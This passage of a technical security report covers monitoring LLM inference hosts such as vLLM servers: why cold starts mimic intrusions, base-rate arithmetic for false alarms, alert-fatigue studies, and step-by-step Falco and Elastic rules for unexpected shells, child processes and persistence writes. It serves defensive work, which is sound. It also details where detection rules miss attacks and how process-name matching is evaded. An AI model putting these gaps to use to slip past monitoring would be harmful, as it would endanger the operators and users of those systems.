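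Swapping part of a model causes loading activity again while the server is handling requests. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. With two settings switched on, an administrator can load one through a web request without restarting the server. The `/update_weights` endpoint replaces the model's weights and requires no API key, even when the operator has set one. As with LiteLLM's default key, defenders may need the request log to tell an authorised swap from an outsider's.

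A restart after a crash repeats the whole sequence. In the June log, the main process stopped when the engine failed, and the container software recorded exit code 0, which normally means success. Software that restarts failed containers would produce a new set of Python processes and compiler runs each time. A configuration fault can cause such a loop, and so can an attacker who keeps trying an exploit that crashes the server.

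| Stage | What a healthy host may do | What it resembles | With full caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container start | Write to the home directory; run pip if the operator has set this up | Adding a login script; fetching a tool | Writes continue |
| Package imports | Start Python; run a C compiler; load plugins; open a socket | Running injected code; compiling a tool | No compiler |
| Hardware detection | Read `/proc/cpuinfo`; run `ldconfig`; open GPU devices | Surveying the machine | Much the same |
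| Model download | Read a token; connect outside; write very large files | Stealing a credential; fetching a payload | No large download |
| Loading | Read large files; run code from pickle or trusted Python files | A malicious model | Same |
| Just-in-time compilation | Run ninja, shells and nvcc; write compiled code and load it | An intruder's shell; building malware | Loads saved code |
| Warm-up | Keep the GPU busy without users | Cryptocurrency mining | Same |
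| Serving | Fetch addresses that users supply; connect to other workers | Probing the internal network | Same |
| Adapter or model swap | Read new files while serving | Planting a changed model | Depends on the files |
| Crash and restart | Stop suddenly and repeat the start | Repeated attempts at an exploit | Shorter |

### "Breached in 86 seconds"

In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Microsoft researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026) argue that AI workloads have made the usual warning signs look normal. They reconstructed an intrusion from Azure Kubernetes Service records. A malicious package arrived in an inference pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together. Eighty-six seconds later, credentials for the pod's cloud identity had left the cluster. The attacker needed no catalogued software flaw and did not escape from the container.

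According to the researchers, production clusters install packages with pip, Python's package installer, thousands of times a day in running pods, and security teams have learned to ignore it. In the case they describe, the pod then requested credentials from the cloud's metadata service, which legitimate workloads also do. The researchers conclude that the problem lies less in the tools than in "what we've decided counts as signal".

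The article gives too little detail to test this on the case it describes. It does not name the package, the process that ran it or the place the credentials went. It is also unclear how the attack arrived. The article opens with a package installed in a running pod, but later says the attacks in its reconstructed incidents arrived in an altered model file that the organisation's own release system deployed. A monitor would record different events for each delivery method.

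A healthy server can look like it is under attack during a cold start. If it fetches its model from cloud storage, it may download code, run it, request cloud credentials and connect to an outside address, in that order. If compilation adds several minutes to start-up, an 86-second intrusion could begin and end in that time, and a team that silenced its alerts during start-up would miss the whole attack.

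A healthy inference server has less reason to run pip. vLLM's instructions tell the operator to install packages before starting the server, and none of the start-up steps above needs pip. Where running pods often install packages, the cause is more likely to be how a team builds its images than a requirement of the inference server. Running a C compiler on a cold start is harder to avoid, as both forum users found.

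Sharma and Sedai also report that almost every pipeline they analysed loads files, including safetensors, `.pt` and `.pkl`, without scanning them. A scan of the two pickle-based types might find code that would run on the host. A safetensors file contains no such code. The main danger is that someone has changed the weights, which neither a scan for code nor a process monitor would detect.

A legitimate request to the metadata service can be identical to a malicious one, but the circumstances can differ. A server that is downloading its model from cloud storage clearly needs credentials. A server has much less reason to request them if it has been answering inference requests for hours and a separate container fetched its model, especially just after an unexplained pip installation.

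## How rare must false matches be for a rule to be usable?

A rule that considers the circumstances of a metadata request will still sometimes match activity on a healthy server. The false-positive rate it can have before people stop reading its alerts depends largely on how many harmless events it checks. A busy fleet produces so many of these events that a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand can make a rule useless.

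### From false-positive rate to precision

Let m be the share of events that are malicious, r the rule's recall and f its false-positive rate. Out of N events, mN are malicious and the rule matches a share r of them, which gives rmN true alerts. The other (1 − m)N events are benign and the rule matches a share f of those, which gives f(1 − m)N false alarms. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

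precision = rm / (rm + f(1 − m))

This is Bayes' rule for the probability that an event is malicious, given that it raised an alert. When malicious events are rare, 1 − m is almost 1, so at least half the alerts are real only if f is at most about rm. Even a rule with perfect recall therefore needs a false-positive rate about as low as the share of malicious events.

ModelScan had a precision of 82% in Ali and Case's test, where a quarter of the files were malicious. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, its precision would fall to 1.4% with the same recall and false-positive rate.

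### Axelsson's argument and the replies

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

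Axelsson imagined a site that produces 1,000,000 audit records and has two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are malicious. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate had to stay below 1 in 100,000 per event. In the published tests he reviewed, the anomaly detectors, which flag departures from normal behaviour, had rates at least ten times that limit. The best signature-based systems, which look for known attack patterns, came close to the limit.

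Axelsson assumed both the number of intrusions and the operator's tolerance for false alarms. He took 50% false alarms as the most that one person could work with, relying on studies of power stations and factories because he knew of no such experiments in computer security. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises one that Dutt and colleagues ran in 2012 with simulated alarms. Some participants trained on a set in which 52% of alarms were real, and others on a set in which 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real, and the group trained on 12% caught fewer threats and made more false accusations.

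Later writers have mostly accepted the arithmetic and looked for ways to make detectors useful despite it. *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability* proposes a single score, which takes the base rate into account, for how much a detector's alarms reduce uncertainty about whether an intrusion is under way. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies policies for how long to wait before acting on alarms, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless.

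Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, estimates how many analysts a network would need to investigate its false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, on a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, every shift would need nearly 37,000 analysts. The estimate applies only if analysts investigate each flagged packet separately, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller for data grouped by session. He also asks researchers to study what their false positives have in common, which few of them do.

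Precision can also change while the share of attacks stays the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. In its tests, precision depended as much on which benign cases were included as on how common attacks were. Likewise, on inference hosts, a team that tests a rule about compilers only on warm starts will measure a much lower false-positive rate than one that includes cold starts.

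### A worked example: 200 hosts

Suppose a company runs 200 inference hosts and each starts 2,000 processes a day, so a rule on process starts checks 400,000 events a day. A false-positive rate of 0.01% gives 40 false alarms a day, or 3,640 in a quarter of 91 days. If one intrusion happens in that quarter and ten of its events match the rule, precision is 10 out of 3,650, or about 0.3%.

To raise at most one false alarm a week, the rule can match no more than one in 2.8 million benign events.

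| False-positive rate | False alarms across the fleet | False alarms per quarter | Precision, with ten true alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 a day | 3,640 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 a day | 364 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.8 a week | 36 | 22% |
| 3.6 in 10,000,000 | 1 a week | 13 | 43% |

Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000 is far too loose for this fleet because he assumed two intrusions a day rather than one a quarter. The table also covers only one rule, and thirty rules that each raised one false alarm a week would together raise about four a day.

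A detector can have high accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, and still raise many false alerts. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tested a detector of flooding attacks with an accuracy of 99.56% and a false-positive rate of 0.56%. At 340 decisions a second, the rate the paper uses for its own network, harmless traffic would set off nearly two false alerts every second.

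### What security teams see, and what they call false

The people who read alerts usually work in a security operations centre. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes its title from one analyst's estimate of the share of false alarms at one such centre. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 staff from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Both samples are small and came through the researchers' contacts with managers, so they cannot show how common false alarms are in the industry.

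The interviews are more useful for showing what staff mean by the term. Some used "false alarm" only for an alert with no security event behind it, and "benign trigger" for an alert where the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity had a legitimate reason. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off a rule for database attacks, because "drop table" is also a database command. The distinction may explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found staff untroubled by false positives, although both kinds of alert take up staff time.

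In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how common each of these categories is. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois and sorted the most recent 14.4 million, from December 2020 to July 2022, by cause. Benign triggers made up 49% and failed attacks 27%, while 24% remained unexplained. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, or 0.008%. An automatic system dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

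A stricter definition of a true positive produces more false positives from the same alerts. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) studied about 30 million network alerts from two organisations over 390 days, during which the security team reported 42 incidents. An alert counted as true only if it led to an incident report, and the team reported an incident only when at least one step of an attack had succeeded. An alert about a real but failed attack was therefore usually a false positive. To measure the unnecessary work each rule caused, they subtracted the incidents it had detected from the alerts it had raised, so repeated alerts about a real incident also counted as unnecessary. About 80% of the rules that fired raised less than one alert a day, and a very small share of rules caused most of the work. Rewritten versions of some noisy rules raised 98% fewer alerts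 in a 27-day trial.

The closest data to an inference fleet come from *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran Falco on 44 production Linux servers for just under six days, and six rules raised 15,060 alerts. Their staged attack caused 1,866 of them, and normal activity caused the other 13,194, or about 52 per server per day. The servers ran business software and the detection rules were the company's own, so an inference host could produce many more or many fewer false alarms.

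| Study | Evidence | What counts as a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Axelsson | A hypothetical site | An alarm on behaviour that is not an intrusion |
| Alahmadi and colleagues | 20 survey responses; 21 interviewees | For some interviewees, an alert without a security event; benign triggers are separate |
| Yang and colleagues | 14.4 million alerts sorted by cause | Benign activity wrongly identified as an attack; benign triggers and failed attacks are separate |
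| Teuwen and colleagues | About 30 million alerts; 42 incidents | Any alert that did not lead to an incident report |
| Uetz and colleagues | 15,060 Falco alerts from 44 servers | Any alert that benign activity caused |

Other definitions differ even more. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) is a survey that still considers Axelsson's constraint a main cause of alert fatigue, but it counts a false positive when an analyst labels a benign alert malicious, which measures the analyst's mistakes rather than the rule's. Erbacher found papers that define "false alarm rate" as the share of alerts that are false. By that definition, the rule with a 0.01% false-positive rate on the invented fleet has a false alarm rate of 99.7%.

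All these calculations assume that someone will recognise a real alert. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* by showing 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. Twelve people are too few for a precise error rate, but the result suggests that analysts may sometimes dismiss a true alert even when they have time to look at it.

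### Many alarms, few causes

The fleet calculation treats every process start as a separate chance of a false alarm. In practice, false alarms come in groups, because whatever triggers a rule on one host often triggers it on others. Suppose the invented company upgrades vLLM on all 200 hosts in one afternoon. Every host has to compile again, and a rule about compilers raises at least 200 alarms. That averages about two a day over the quarter, but they all arrive that afternoon, and the upgrade explains all of them.

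Two causes produced about three quarters of the seven million benign triggers that Yang and colleagues identified. Outside firms hired to test the centre's defences set off 2.7 million, and failures in the logging system set off nearly 2.6 million. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that a flood of unusual network traffic turned out to come from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the security team.

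A count of alarms therefore overstates the work if a few causes explain most of them. If the 3,640 quarterly false alarms on the invented fleet all came from five scheduled scripts, the team would have five scripts to investigate, plus the intrusion. A low average can also understate the risk from surges. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures come from sudden surges that overwhelm analysts, not from the usual background alerts. A real intrusion is also easier to miss during a surge with a known cause, since a responder who has just closed 199 similar alarms is likely to close the next one too. In June, responders at OpenAI let a test run continue once they traced a port scan to it.

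Counting events can also understate a rule's recall, because matching one event may be enough to reveal the whole intrusion. If an intrusion consists of ten events and the rule has an independent 30% chance of matching each, the chance that it matches at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But real events are not independent. The LMDeploy attacker started no processes, so a rule on process starts would have missed the whole session, no matter how many requests it contained.

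The 1,114 true alerts in Illinois came from three successful attacks, which set off 1,101, 12 and 1 alerts. Only 0.008% of all alerts were true, but the monitor raised at least one for each of the three attacks. The 1,101 alerts began only after the attacker had taken over a database server and started scanning other machines, and almost three and a half hours passed before an analyst cut the server off. Over the full four years, network alerts missed four of eleven successful attacks.

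### What a quiet trial proves

Seeing no false alarms while testing a new rule doesn't prove that its false-alarm rate is zero. Suppose the rule has run for n independent trials, each with probability p of a false alarm. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

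Suppose the invented company runs a rule for 600 host-days, which is three days on all 200 hosts, and sees no false alarms. The true rate could still be as high as 3/600, or 0.005 per host-day. Across 200 hosts, that is one false alarm a day, seven times the target of one a week. To support that target, the company would need 4,200 host-days without a false alarm, which is three weeks on all 200 hosts.

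Even that assumes host-days are independent, which they are not when 200 hosts run the same image on the same day. If upgrades cause most of the false alarms, the number of upgrades in the trial matters more than the number of host-days. For small n, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n. After ten upgrades without a false alarm, it gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance that the next upgrade will set off the rule.

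## How is a rule for unexpected shells and child processes written?

A shell on an inference host may come from an intruder, an engineer debugging a crash or a build tool compiling code for the GPU. A rule can often tell these apart by what started the shell, the exact command and how long the server has been running. The example below starts with a rule that matches every shell and refines it through five versions. Most of the changes remove false alarms but also make the rule miss some intrusions.

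Suppose the invented company with 200 hosts starts each container with `python3 /opt/launch.py vllm serve /models/m`. The launcher, `launch.py`, runs a script that prepares the disk, starts vLLM, and then runs a health-check script once a minute. During a cold start, the container's processes look like this:

```
python3 /opt/launch.py vllm serve /models/m
├─ sh /opt/health.sh
└─ vllm serve /models/m
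   └─ python3 (vLLM's engine)
      └─ ninja
         └─ sh -c "/usr/local/cuda/bin/nvcc ..."
```

### Any shell in the container

```yaml
condition: >
  spawned_process and container and shell_procs
  and container.image.repository in (inference_images)
```

The last term limits the rule to a list of images that the company uses for inference.

This version catches an injected command that runs through a shell, a pickle file that starts a shell while loading, and an intruder who opens a session with stolen cluster access. It misses an attack that starts another program directly, as happened when the gateway on Wiz's LiteLLM decoy started Python.

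The rule raises too many false alarms to be usable. The health check alone triggers 1,440 a day on each host, or 288,000 across the fleet, and every build command that ninja runs during a cold start triggers another.

Falco's "Terminal shell in container" avoids nearly all of these. It matches only an interactive shell that is the entry point into the container, as with `kubectl exec`, the Kubernetes command for running a program in an existing container. A shell that an attacker starts through a flaw in the server normally has no terminal, and its parent is the server or one of its workers. The rule can therefore miss the kind of intrusion that most concerns an inference team. The Falco project suggests using the rule mainly as an audit record to consult when other rules fire in the same container, and comparing its alerts with the Kubernetes audit log to find whose account opened the session.

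### A shell below the server

```yaml
condition: >
  spawned_process and container and shell_procs
  and container.image.repository in (inference_images)
  and proc.acmdline contains "vllm serve"
```

According to Falco's *Supported Fields for Conditions and Outputs*, `proc.acmdline` without a number searches the command lines of all of a process's ancestors. The new term therefore matches any shell descended from a process whose command line contains `vllm serve`.

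This version catches a shell that an outsider starts by exploiting a flaw in any vLLM process. It misses sessions opened with `kubectl exec`, because the container software, not vLLM, starts them, so the company should keep the terminal rule as well. For the same reason, health checks that Docker or Kubernetes runs directly don't trigger this version.

The launcher's two scripts still match, because the launcher's command line also contains `vllm serve`. A more exact string could separate the launcher from the server, but it would depend on where the package manager installed vLLM. Ninja's shells also match.

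### Direct parent or any ancestor?

The rule could instead check only the direct parent, with `proc.pcmdline contains "vllm serve"`. That would exclude shells whose parent is ninja. But it would miss a command injected into vLLM's engine if the engine is a fresh Python interpreter, as the June log suggests, because the engine's command line would contain Python's standard code for starting a child process and wouldn't mention vLLM. It would also miss an attack that goes through another program. For example, if the server starts Python and Python starts a shell, the shell's parent is Python.

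Searching all ancestors finds these cases, but it takes more work and also matches every harmless shell below the server, however distant. The rules file from Falco (2023) checks four levels of ancestry to recognise one company's security scanner, which avoids the work of searching the whole chain, according to a comment in the file. The extra work matters less here because `proc.acmdline` comes last in the condition, so Falco searches the ancestors only for a new shell in an inference container, not for each of the thousands of system calls during loading.

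A rule can also combine the two methods. Falco's default rule "Run shell untrusted" matches any shell descended from a list of protected programs, but has a separate list of direct parents that may start shells. `runsv`, which starts and supervises services, is on both lists. It can run its own start and stop scripts, but a shell started by one of its services raises an alert. The company's launcher has a role similar to that of `runsv`.

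Both methods depend on Falco's record of parent processes. According to Falco, the parent may already have exited when a shell starts, and an event dropped during a busy model load can leave a gap in the chain of parents.

### Why "python" is a poor name for a server

The condition `proc.pname = python3` would cover vLLM, SGLang and most home-made servers, but on the example host it would also match the launcher, and elsewhere it would match package installers, notebooks and an engineer's scripts. Falco's developers had the same problem with Node.js, which runs both long-lived web servers and build scripts. According to a comment in the 2023 rules file, shells are very likely in the build scripts, so Falco leaves Node.js unprotected unless an operator opts in. The file's list of protected programs contains web servers, databases and mail servers, but neither Python nor any inference server,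 so "Run shell untrusted" would not match a shell below vLLM in the example container.

The process name is also unreliable. A server started with the `vllm` command may appear as `vllm`, while the same code started as a Python module appears as `python3`. According to Falco, a process can have a different name from its program file because programs can name themselves. Falco normally takes the name from the system call but sometimes reads it from `/proc`, so a process that renames itself could appear under either name. The kernel also truncates long names, which is why one exception in "Run shell untrusted" is written as `nvidia-installe`.

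The program's full path is a better test for compiled servers such as Triton Inference Server and Ollama. It doesn't help with vLLM, because the path leads to the Python interpreter. For Python servers, the most practical test is to match both the container image and text from the command line, and the team has to revise it whenever the launch command changes.

### Excluding start-up scripts and health checks

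```yaml
  and not (proc.pcmdline startswith "python3 /opt/launch.py"
    and proc.args in ("/opt/prepare.sh", "/opt/health.sh"))
```

Adding this exception to the previous condition stops the rule from matching the launcher's two scripts, which eliminates the 288,000 daily alarms they caused. The rule still catches any other shell that the launcher starts and every shell below vLLM in the process tree. On a healthy host, most of the remaining alarms come from shells that ninja starts.

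The exception creates a new gap because it checks the scripts' paths but not their contents. If someone alters `health.sh`, the rule raises no alert when the launcher runs it, so the company needs a separate rule to detect writes to these two files.

Start-up commands and health checks commonly cause false alarms in published rules. Elastic's *Web Server Exploitation Detected via Defend for Containers* matches suspicious shell commands under web servers, but according to its guide, servers may legitimately use `sh -c` to create configuration files or repair permissions when a container starts. Falco has a field that marks processes belonging to a container's configured health check, so a team can exclude those processes and keep a broader rule.

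Exceptions for health checks can easily become too broad. Falco's optional rule for shells under web servers excludes any command that begins with `sh -c /usr/bin` and any that contains the word "healthcheck". Most of a Linux system's ordinary tools are in `/usr/bin`, so the first exception covers far more than health checks.

### Excluding known compiler calls

The remaining shells come from FlashInfer's build, and an exception for them should require the right parent, program and arguments all at once:

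```yaml
- macro: flashinfer_build_shell
  condition: >
    proc.pexepath = /usr/bin/ninja
    and proc.exepath = /usr/bin/dash
    and proc.args startswith "-c /usr/local/cuda/bin/nvcc"
    and proc.args contains "/.cache/flashinfer/"
```

The exception is then added to the rule as `and not flashinfer_build_shell`. An exception that checked only the program path would allow every shell on the machine. One that checked only the parent would allow anything ninja ran, and one that checked only the arguments would allow the same command from any process.

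Ninja calls `/bin/sh`, which on Ubuntu and Debian is a link to dash. Falco's `proc.exepath` field gives the link's target, so an exception for `/bin/sh` would never match. Falco also keeps only the first 4,096 bytes of the arguments. A compiler command with many include directories can exceed that limit, and if the cache directory appears near the end, the last line of the macro will fail. A real build also has other steps, such as linking, and each needs its own clause.

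With these exceptions, the rule should not raise alarms on an ordinary cold start. It still raises false alarms when an upgrade moves the compiler or when another library starts building code through a shell. It also now misses harmful code that the normal build process compiles, for instance from an altered source file, because each command looks normal.

Web servers sometimes run compilers as well. Elastic's *Suspicious Command Execution via Web Server* (2026) has an exception for gcc when the parent is Varnish, a web cache that compiles its configuration. Another exception allows the web server Gunicorn to run one exact command that checks a certificate's expiry date. Both exceptions pair a parent with a command, as the macro above does. A broader exception covers every command under any Python process whose command line contains `hive_server.py`. It is easier to maintain, but if an attacker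 exploited that server, the rule would not match any process the server started.

### After an hour of serving

After an hour of answering requests, a healthy server has far fewer reasons to start a shell than it had in its first minutes. The company can therefore use a broader condition later on, and this one covers any new program below vLLM, not only shells:

```yaml
condition: >
  spawned_process and container
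  and container.image.repository in (inference_images)
  and proc.acmdline contains "vllm serve"
  and container.duration > 3600000000000
  and not launcher_script
  and not health_check_curl
```

`launcher_script` is the earlier exception for the launcher's scripts, saved as a macro. `health_check_curl` allows the one program that the health script starts, again matching it by parent, path and arguments. Elastic's *Falco Integration* describes `container.duration` as the number of nanoseconds since the container started, so the value in the rule is one hour.

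This version catches an attacker who makes the server start Python, a download tool or a renamed miner without a shell. It has no exception for compilers, because a compiler running at this stage is worth an alert unless the team knows that Triton compiles kernels this late on its servers. One late compilation can raise several alerts, because gcc starts other programs to do parts of its work. A worker that crashes and restarts inside the same container can also trigger the rule.

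For its own shell rule, Falco suggests using the age of the direct parent to recognise long-running applications. That works when the server starts the shell itself, but not when ninja does, because ninja is always new even if the server has run for a week. Using the container's age avoids this problem, but it only roughly indicates when the server is ready. A very large model may still be downloading after an hour, and if the launcher restarts vLLM without replacing the container, a second cold start will look like late activity.

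The length of time a rule treats a process as new has to suit the server. Falco's 2023 rules file sets it to five seconds, which is far too short for a vLLM server that spends minutes compiling.

The one-hour rule can't replace the shell rule, because an intrusion as fast as the 86-second one that Sharma and Sedai describe could be over before the one-hour rule takes effect. The table shows which activities would raise an alert under each version, assuming an injected command doesn't resemble one of the exceptions.

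| Activity | Any shell | Shell below server | Scripts excluded | Compiler calls excluded | Any child after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session opened with `kubectl exec` | Alert | None | None | None | None |
| Launcher's health check | Alert | Alert | None | None | None |
| Ninja's shell on a cold start | Alert | Alert | Alert | None | None |
| Injected shell during start-up | Alert | Alert | Alert | Alert | None |
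| Injected shell after two hours | Alert | Alert | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Python started by injected code after two hours | None | None | None | None | Alert |
| Injected code that stays inside the server | None | None | None | None | None |

The company would do best to run the last two versions together with Falco's terminal rule. It could give the one-hour rule a higher priority, because an alert from a server that has been running quietly has fewer harmless explanations.

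### Does Elastic's web-server rule cover inference servers?

An inference server answers web requests, so a team might expect a general web-server rule to cover it. Elastic's rule *Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server* (2023, last updated October 2026) has four parts. The opening line selects newly started programs on Linux, much like Falco's `spawned_process`. The second part lists parent programs, the third describes suspicious children, and the last contains exceptions.

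The parent list includes nginx, Apache, Flask, Uvicorn and Gunicorn. A process whose name begins with "python" matches only if its command line contains one of eight strings, such as `uvicorn`, `app.py` or `server.py`. The table shows whether common ways of starting an inference server match the list.

| Launch command | Does the parent match? |
|---|---|
| `vllm serve /models/m` | No |
| `python3 -m vllm.entrypoints.openai.api_server` | No, because the command has no `.py` |
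| `python3 -m sglang.launch_server` | No, for the same reason |
| `tritonserver` | No |
| `ollama serve` | No |
| `uvicorn app:app` | Yes |
| `python3 app.py` | Yes |

The rule covers many home-made Python servers but not the four inference servers above when they are launched in the usual way. A small change to the launch command can alter this. For example, setting vLLM's logging option `--uvicorn-log-level` puts the text `uvicorn` on the command line, so the rule then covers children of vLLM's main Python process. It may still not cover the engine's children, because it checks only the direct parent.

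The rule does not match a plain shell, even when the parent process matches. Its list of suspicious children includes `curl`, `whoami`, `chmod` and cloud tools, but not `bash`, `sh` or Python. Even if LiteLLM had been on the parent list, the rule would have matched the Python process on Wiz's decoy only if the interpreter was in one of the suspicious directories.

Those directories, which include `/tmp`, `/root` and users' home directories, can also cause false alarms. If an engineer installs a custom server in a home directory, the rule can match when the server starts its own Python interpreter or a build tool from there.

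Elastic's rule for suspicious commands, created in June 2026, fills part of the gap. It uses nearly the same parent list and does match a shell, but only if the shell receives a command through `-c` that contains suspicious text. Examples are a path to cloud credentials, a decoding tool or `/proc/*/environ`, which attackers read in the Hugging Face and LiteLLM cases. The rule raises no alert when a shell runs an ordinary-looking command.

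Elastic tags both rules "Noise: High", yet in its guide to the child-process rule it tells analysts that the activity is unlikely to be legitimate. Elastic gives no false-positive rate for either rule, so a team that adds vLLM to the parent list has to measure the rate on its own hosts. In a third rule, *Unusual Child Execution via Web Server*, Elastic instead assumes that child processes of web servers are common, so the rule alerts only on those it has not recorded before.

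### When compiling is the warning sign

Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* detects AI programs that start compilers. It is meant to catch attackers who use a language model on the victim's machine to write and build malware. The first part of the query lists the AI programs that count as direct parents, including Ollama, llama-server, desktop chat programs and coding assistants. Python counts only when its command line contains the name of one of eight frameworks, such as LangChain or CrewAI.

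The second part lists compilers and packaging tools. For gcc and clang, the command must name an output file and a source file in C or a related language. Triton's call to gcc during a cold start names both. The list doesn't include ninja or nvcc.

As published, the rule is unlikely to alert on a vLLM or SGLang host, because neither server is on its parent list. The inference servers it does list, Ollama and llama-server, normally ship with their GPU code already compiled. A defender might reasonably want to add vLLM, but the rule would then flag Triton's normal compilation on every cold start.

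The accompanying guide would make such a false alarm harder to recognise. It calls compilation by AI processes without human involvement "unusual", and its notes on false positives mention only developers' tools. It tells analysts to check whether the output is in `/tmp` or `.cache`, which it describes as common places to prepare malware, but PyTorch and FlashInfer put compiled code there by default. The suggested response starts by terminating the AI process, which would take the service offline on a healthy inference host.

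The rule makes more sense for a program that has no reason to compile. If the operator has installed compiled kernels in advance, a compiler running under the inference server would be strong evidence that something had changed. The evidence has to come from when the compiler runs and the exact command used if the host compiles at start-up.

### Attacks that start no process

None of these rules can match code that acts inside the server process, because that code starts no child process. The rules would not have raised an alert during the LMDeploy attack or the first file thefts at Hugging Face.

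Attackers can also evade conditions based on process names and command lines. According to Falco, argument matching in one of its own rules "can generally be bypassed quite easily".

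## Which file writes should count as an attempt to persist?

Code that runs only inside the server process disappears when the process ends. To keep access after that, an intruder on the machine usually has to leave something on disk that another program will run later. This is called persistence, and the RAGFlow attackers achieved it by changing a start-up module. A monitor can record when a process opens such a file for writing, but the event doesn't show what the process writes, so a rule has to rely on the file's path and the process responsible.

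A file write is more suspicious when a healthy server rarely writes to that path. An inference server almost never writes to the places where Linux keeps scheduled tasks, services and login keys. The files that Python runs at start-up normally change only when someone installs a package. The server's own caches and model directories change all the time.

### Scheduled tasks, services, login keys and shell files

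The scheduler, cron, runs tasks listed in files under `/etc` and `/var/spool/cron`. systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, reads a definition file for each one. An SSH server lets in anyone who holds a key listed in `authorized_keys`, and shells run files such as `.bashrc` when they start. Answering model requests involves writing to none of these, so a rule can rely on the path alone:

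```yaml
condition: >
  open_write and (
    fd.name contains "/etc/cron"
    or fd.name contains "/var/spool/cron/"
    or fd.name contains "/systemd/system/"
    or fd.name contains "/systemd/user/"
    or fd.name endswith "/.ssh/authorized_keys"
    or fd.filename in (.bashrc, .profile, .bash_profile, .zshrc))
```

Falco's `open_write` macro matches events where a file is successfully opened for writing. The rule has no exception for the server or its child processes. Elastic likewise advises alerting on outcomes such as persistence even when the parent process is an approved program.

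Inside an inference container, this rule should raise almost no false alarms. On the host, it can be triggered by system updates that install services and scheduled tasks, and by set-up tools that add SSH keys. One of Falco's broader rules already exempts cloud-init and a Google account service, both of which write SSH keys. The persistence rule should not cover all of `~/.config`, because vLLM keeps its usage statistics there.

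Falco has separate rules for shell files, cron and `authorized_keys`, but a standard installation does not load them. The shell-file rule ignores writes by shells. According to Falco, these writes are often noisy, but ignoring them can cause missed detections. An inference host has few interactive shells, so a team can probably remove that exclusion. The cron rule matches writes to paths beginning with `/etc/cron` and any launch of the `crontab` program. By Falco's own description, it is "highly generic" and needs adjusting to each environment. None of the three rules covers systemd's service files. A broader rule for all of `/etc` would catch writes to some of them, but according to Falco it can be noisy on systems that update often.

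### Files that Python runs at start-up

Each time Python starts, it looks in its package directory, `site-packages`, for files ending in `.pth`. Most only list extra directories to search for modules, but Python executes any line that begins with `import`. It then tries to load modules called `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`. Newer versions also run code named in `.start` files. All this happens before the program's own code runs, in every Python process that uses the directory, so one file can affect vLLM's main process, its engine and an engineer's script.

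```yaml
condition: >
  open_write and container
  and container.image.repository in (inference_images)
  and (fd.filename in (sitecustomize.py, usercustomize.py)
    or (fd.name contains "-packages/"
      and (fd.name endswith ".pth" or fd.name endswith ".start")))
```

The substring `-packages/` also matches `dist-packages`, the name that Debian and Ubuntu use. The rule must check the directory as well as the file ending because PyTorch users often save model weights in `.pth` files. If it checked only the ending, it would match ordinary model downloads.

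Package installation causes most of the false alarms, because pip writes to the same directory and some legitimate packages include a `.pth` file. An altered release of a real package produces the same kind of event as a clean one, so an exception for pip would silence these false alarms but also the alert for a malicious package.

If the invented company with 200 hosts installs all its packages while building the container image, the rule should rarely fire on running containers. Falco's rule for package managers similarly recommends deploying a new container instead of changing a running one. In clusters like those Sharma and Sedai describe, where running pods routinely install packages, the rule is more useful as a record to consult during an investigation than as an alert. The team should also test the rule with the company's own installer, because some installers link finished files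 into place instead of opening them there for writing.

### Caches and model directories

Because a healthy server fills its own caches, a rule on the path alone would match every cold start. A more useful rule checks who is writing:

```yaml
condition: >
  open_write
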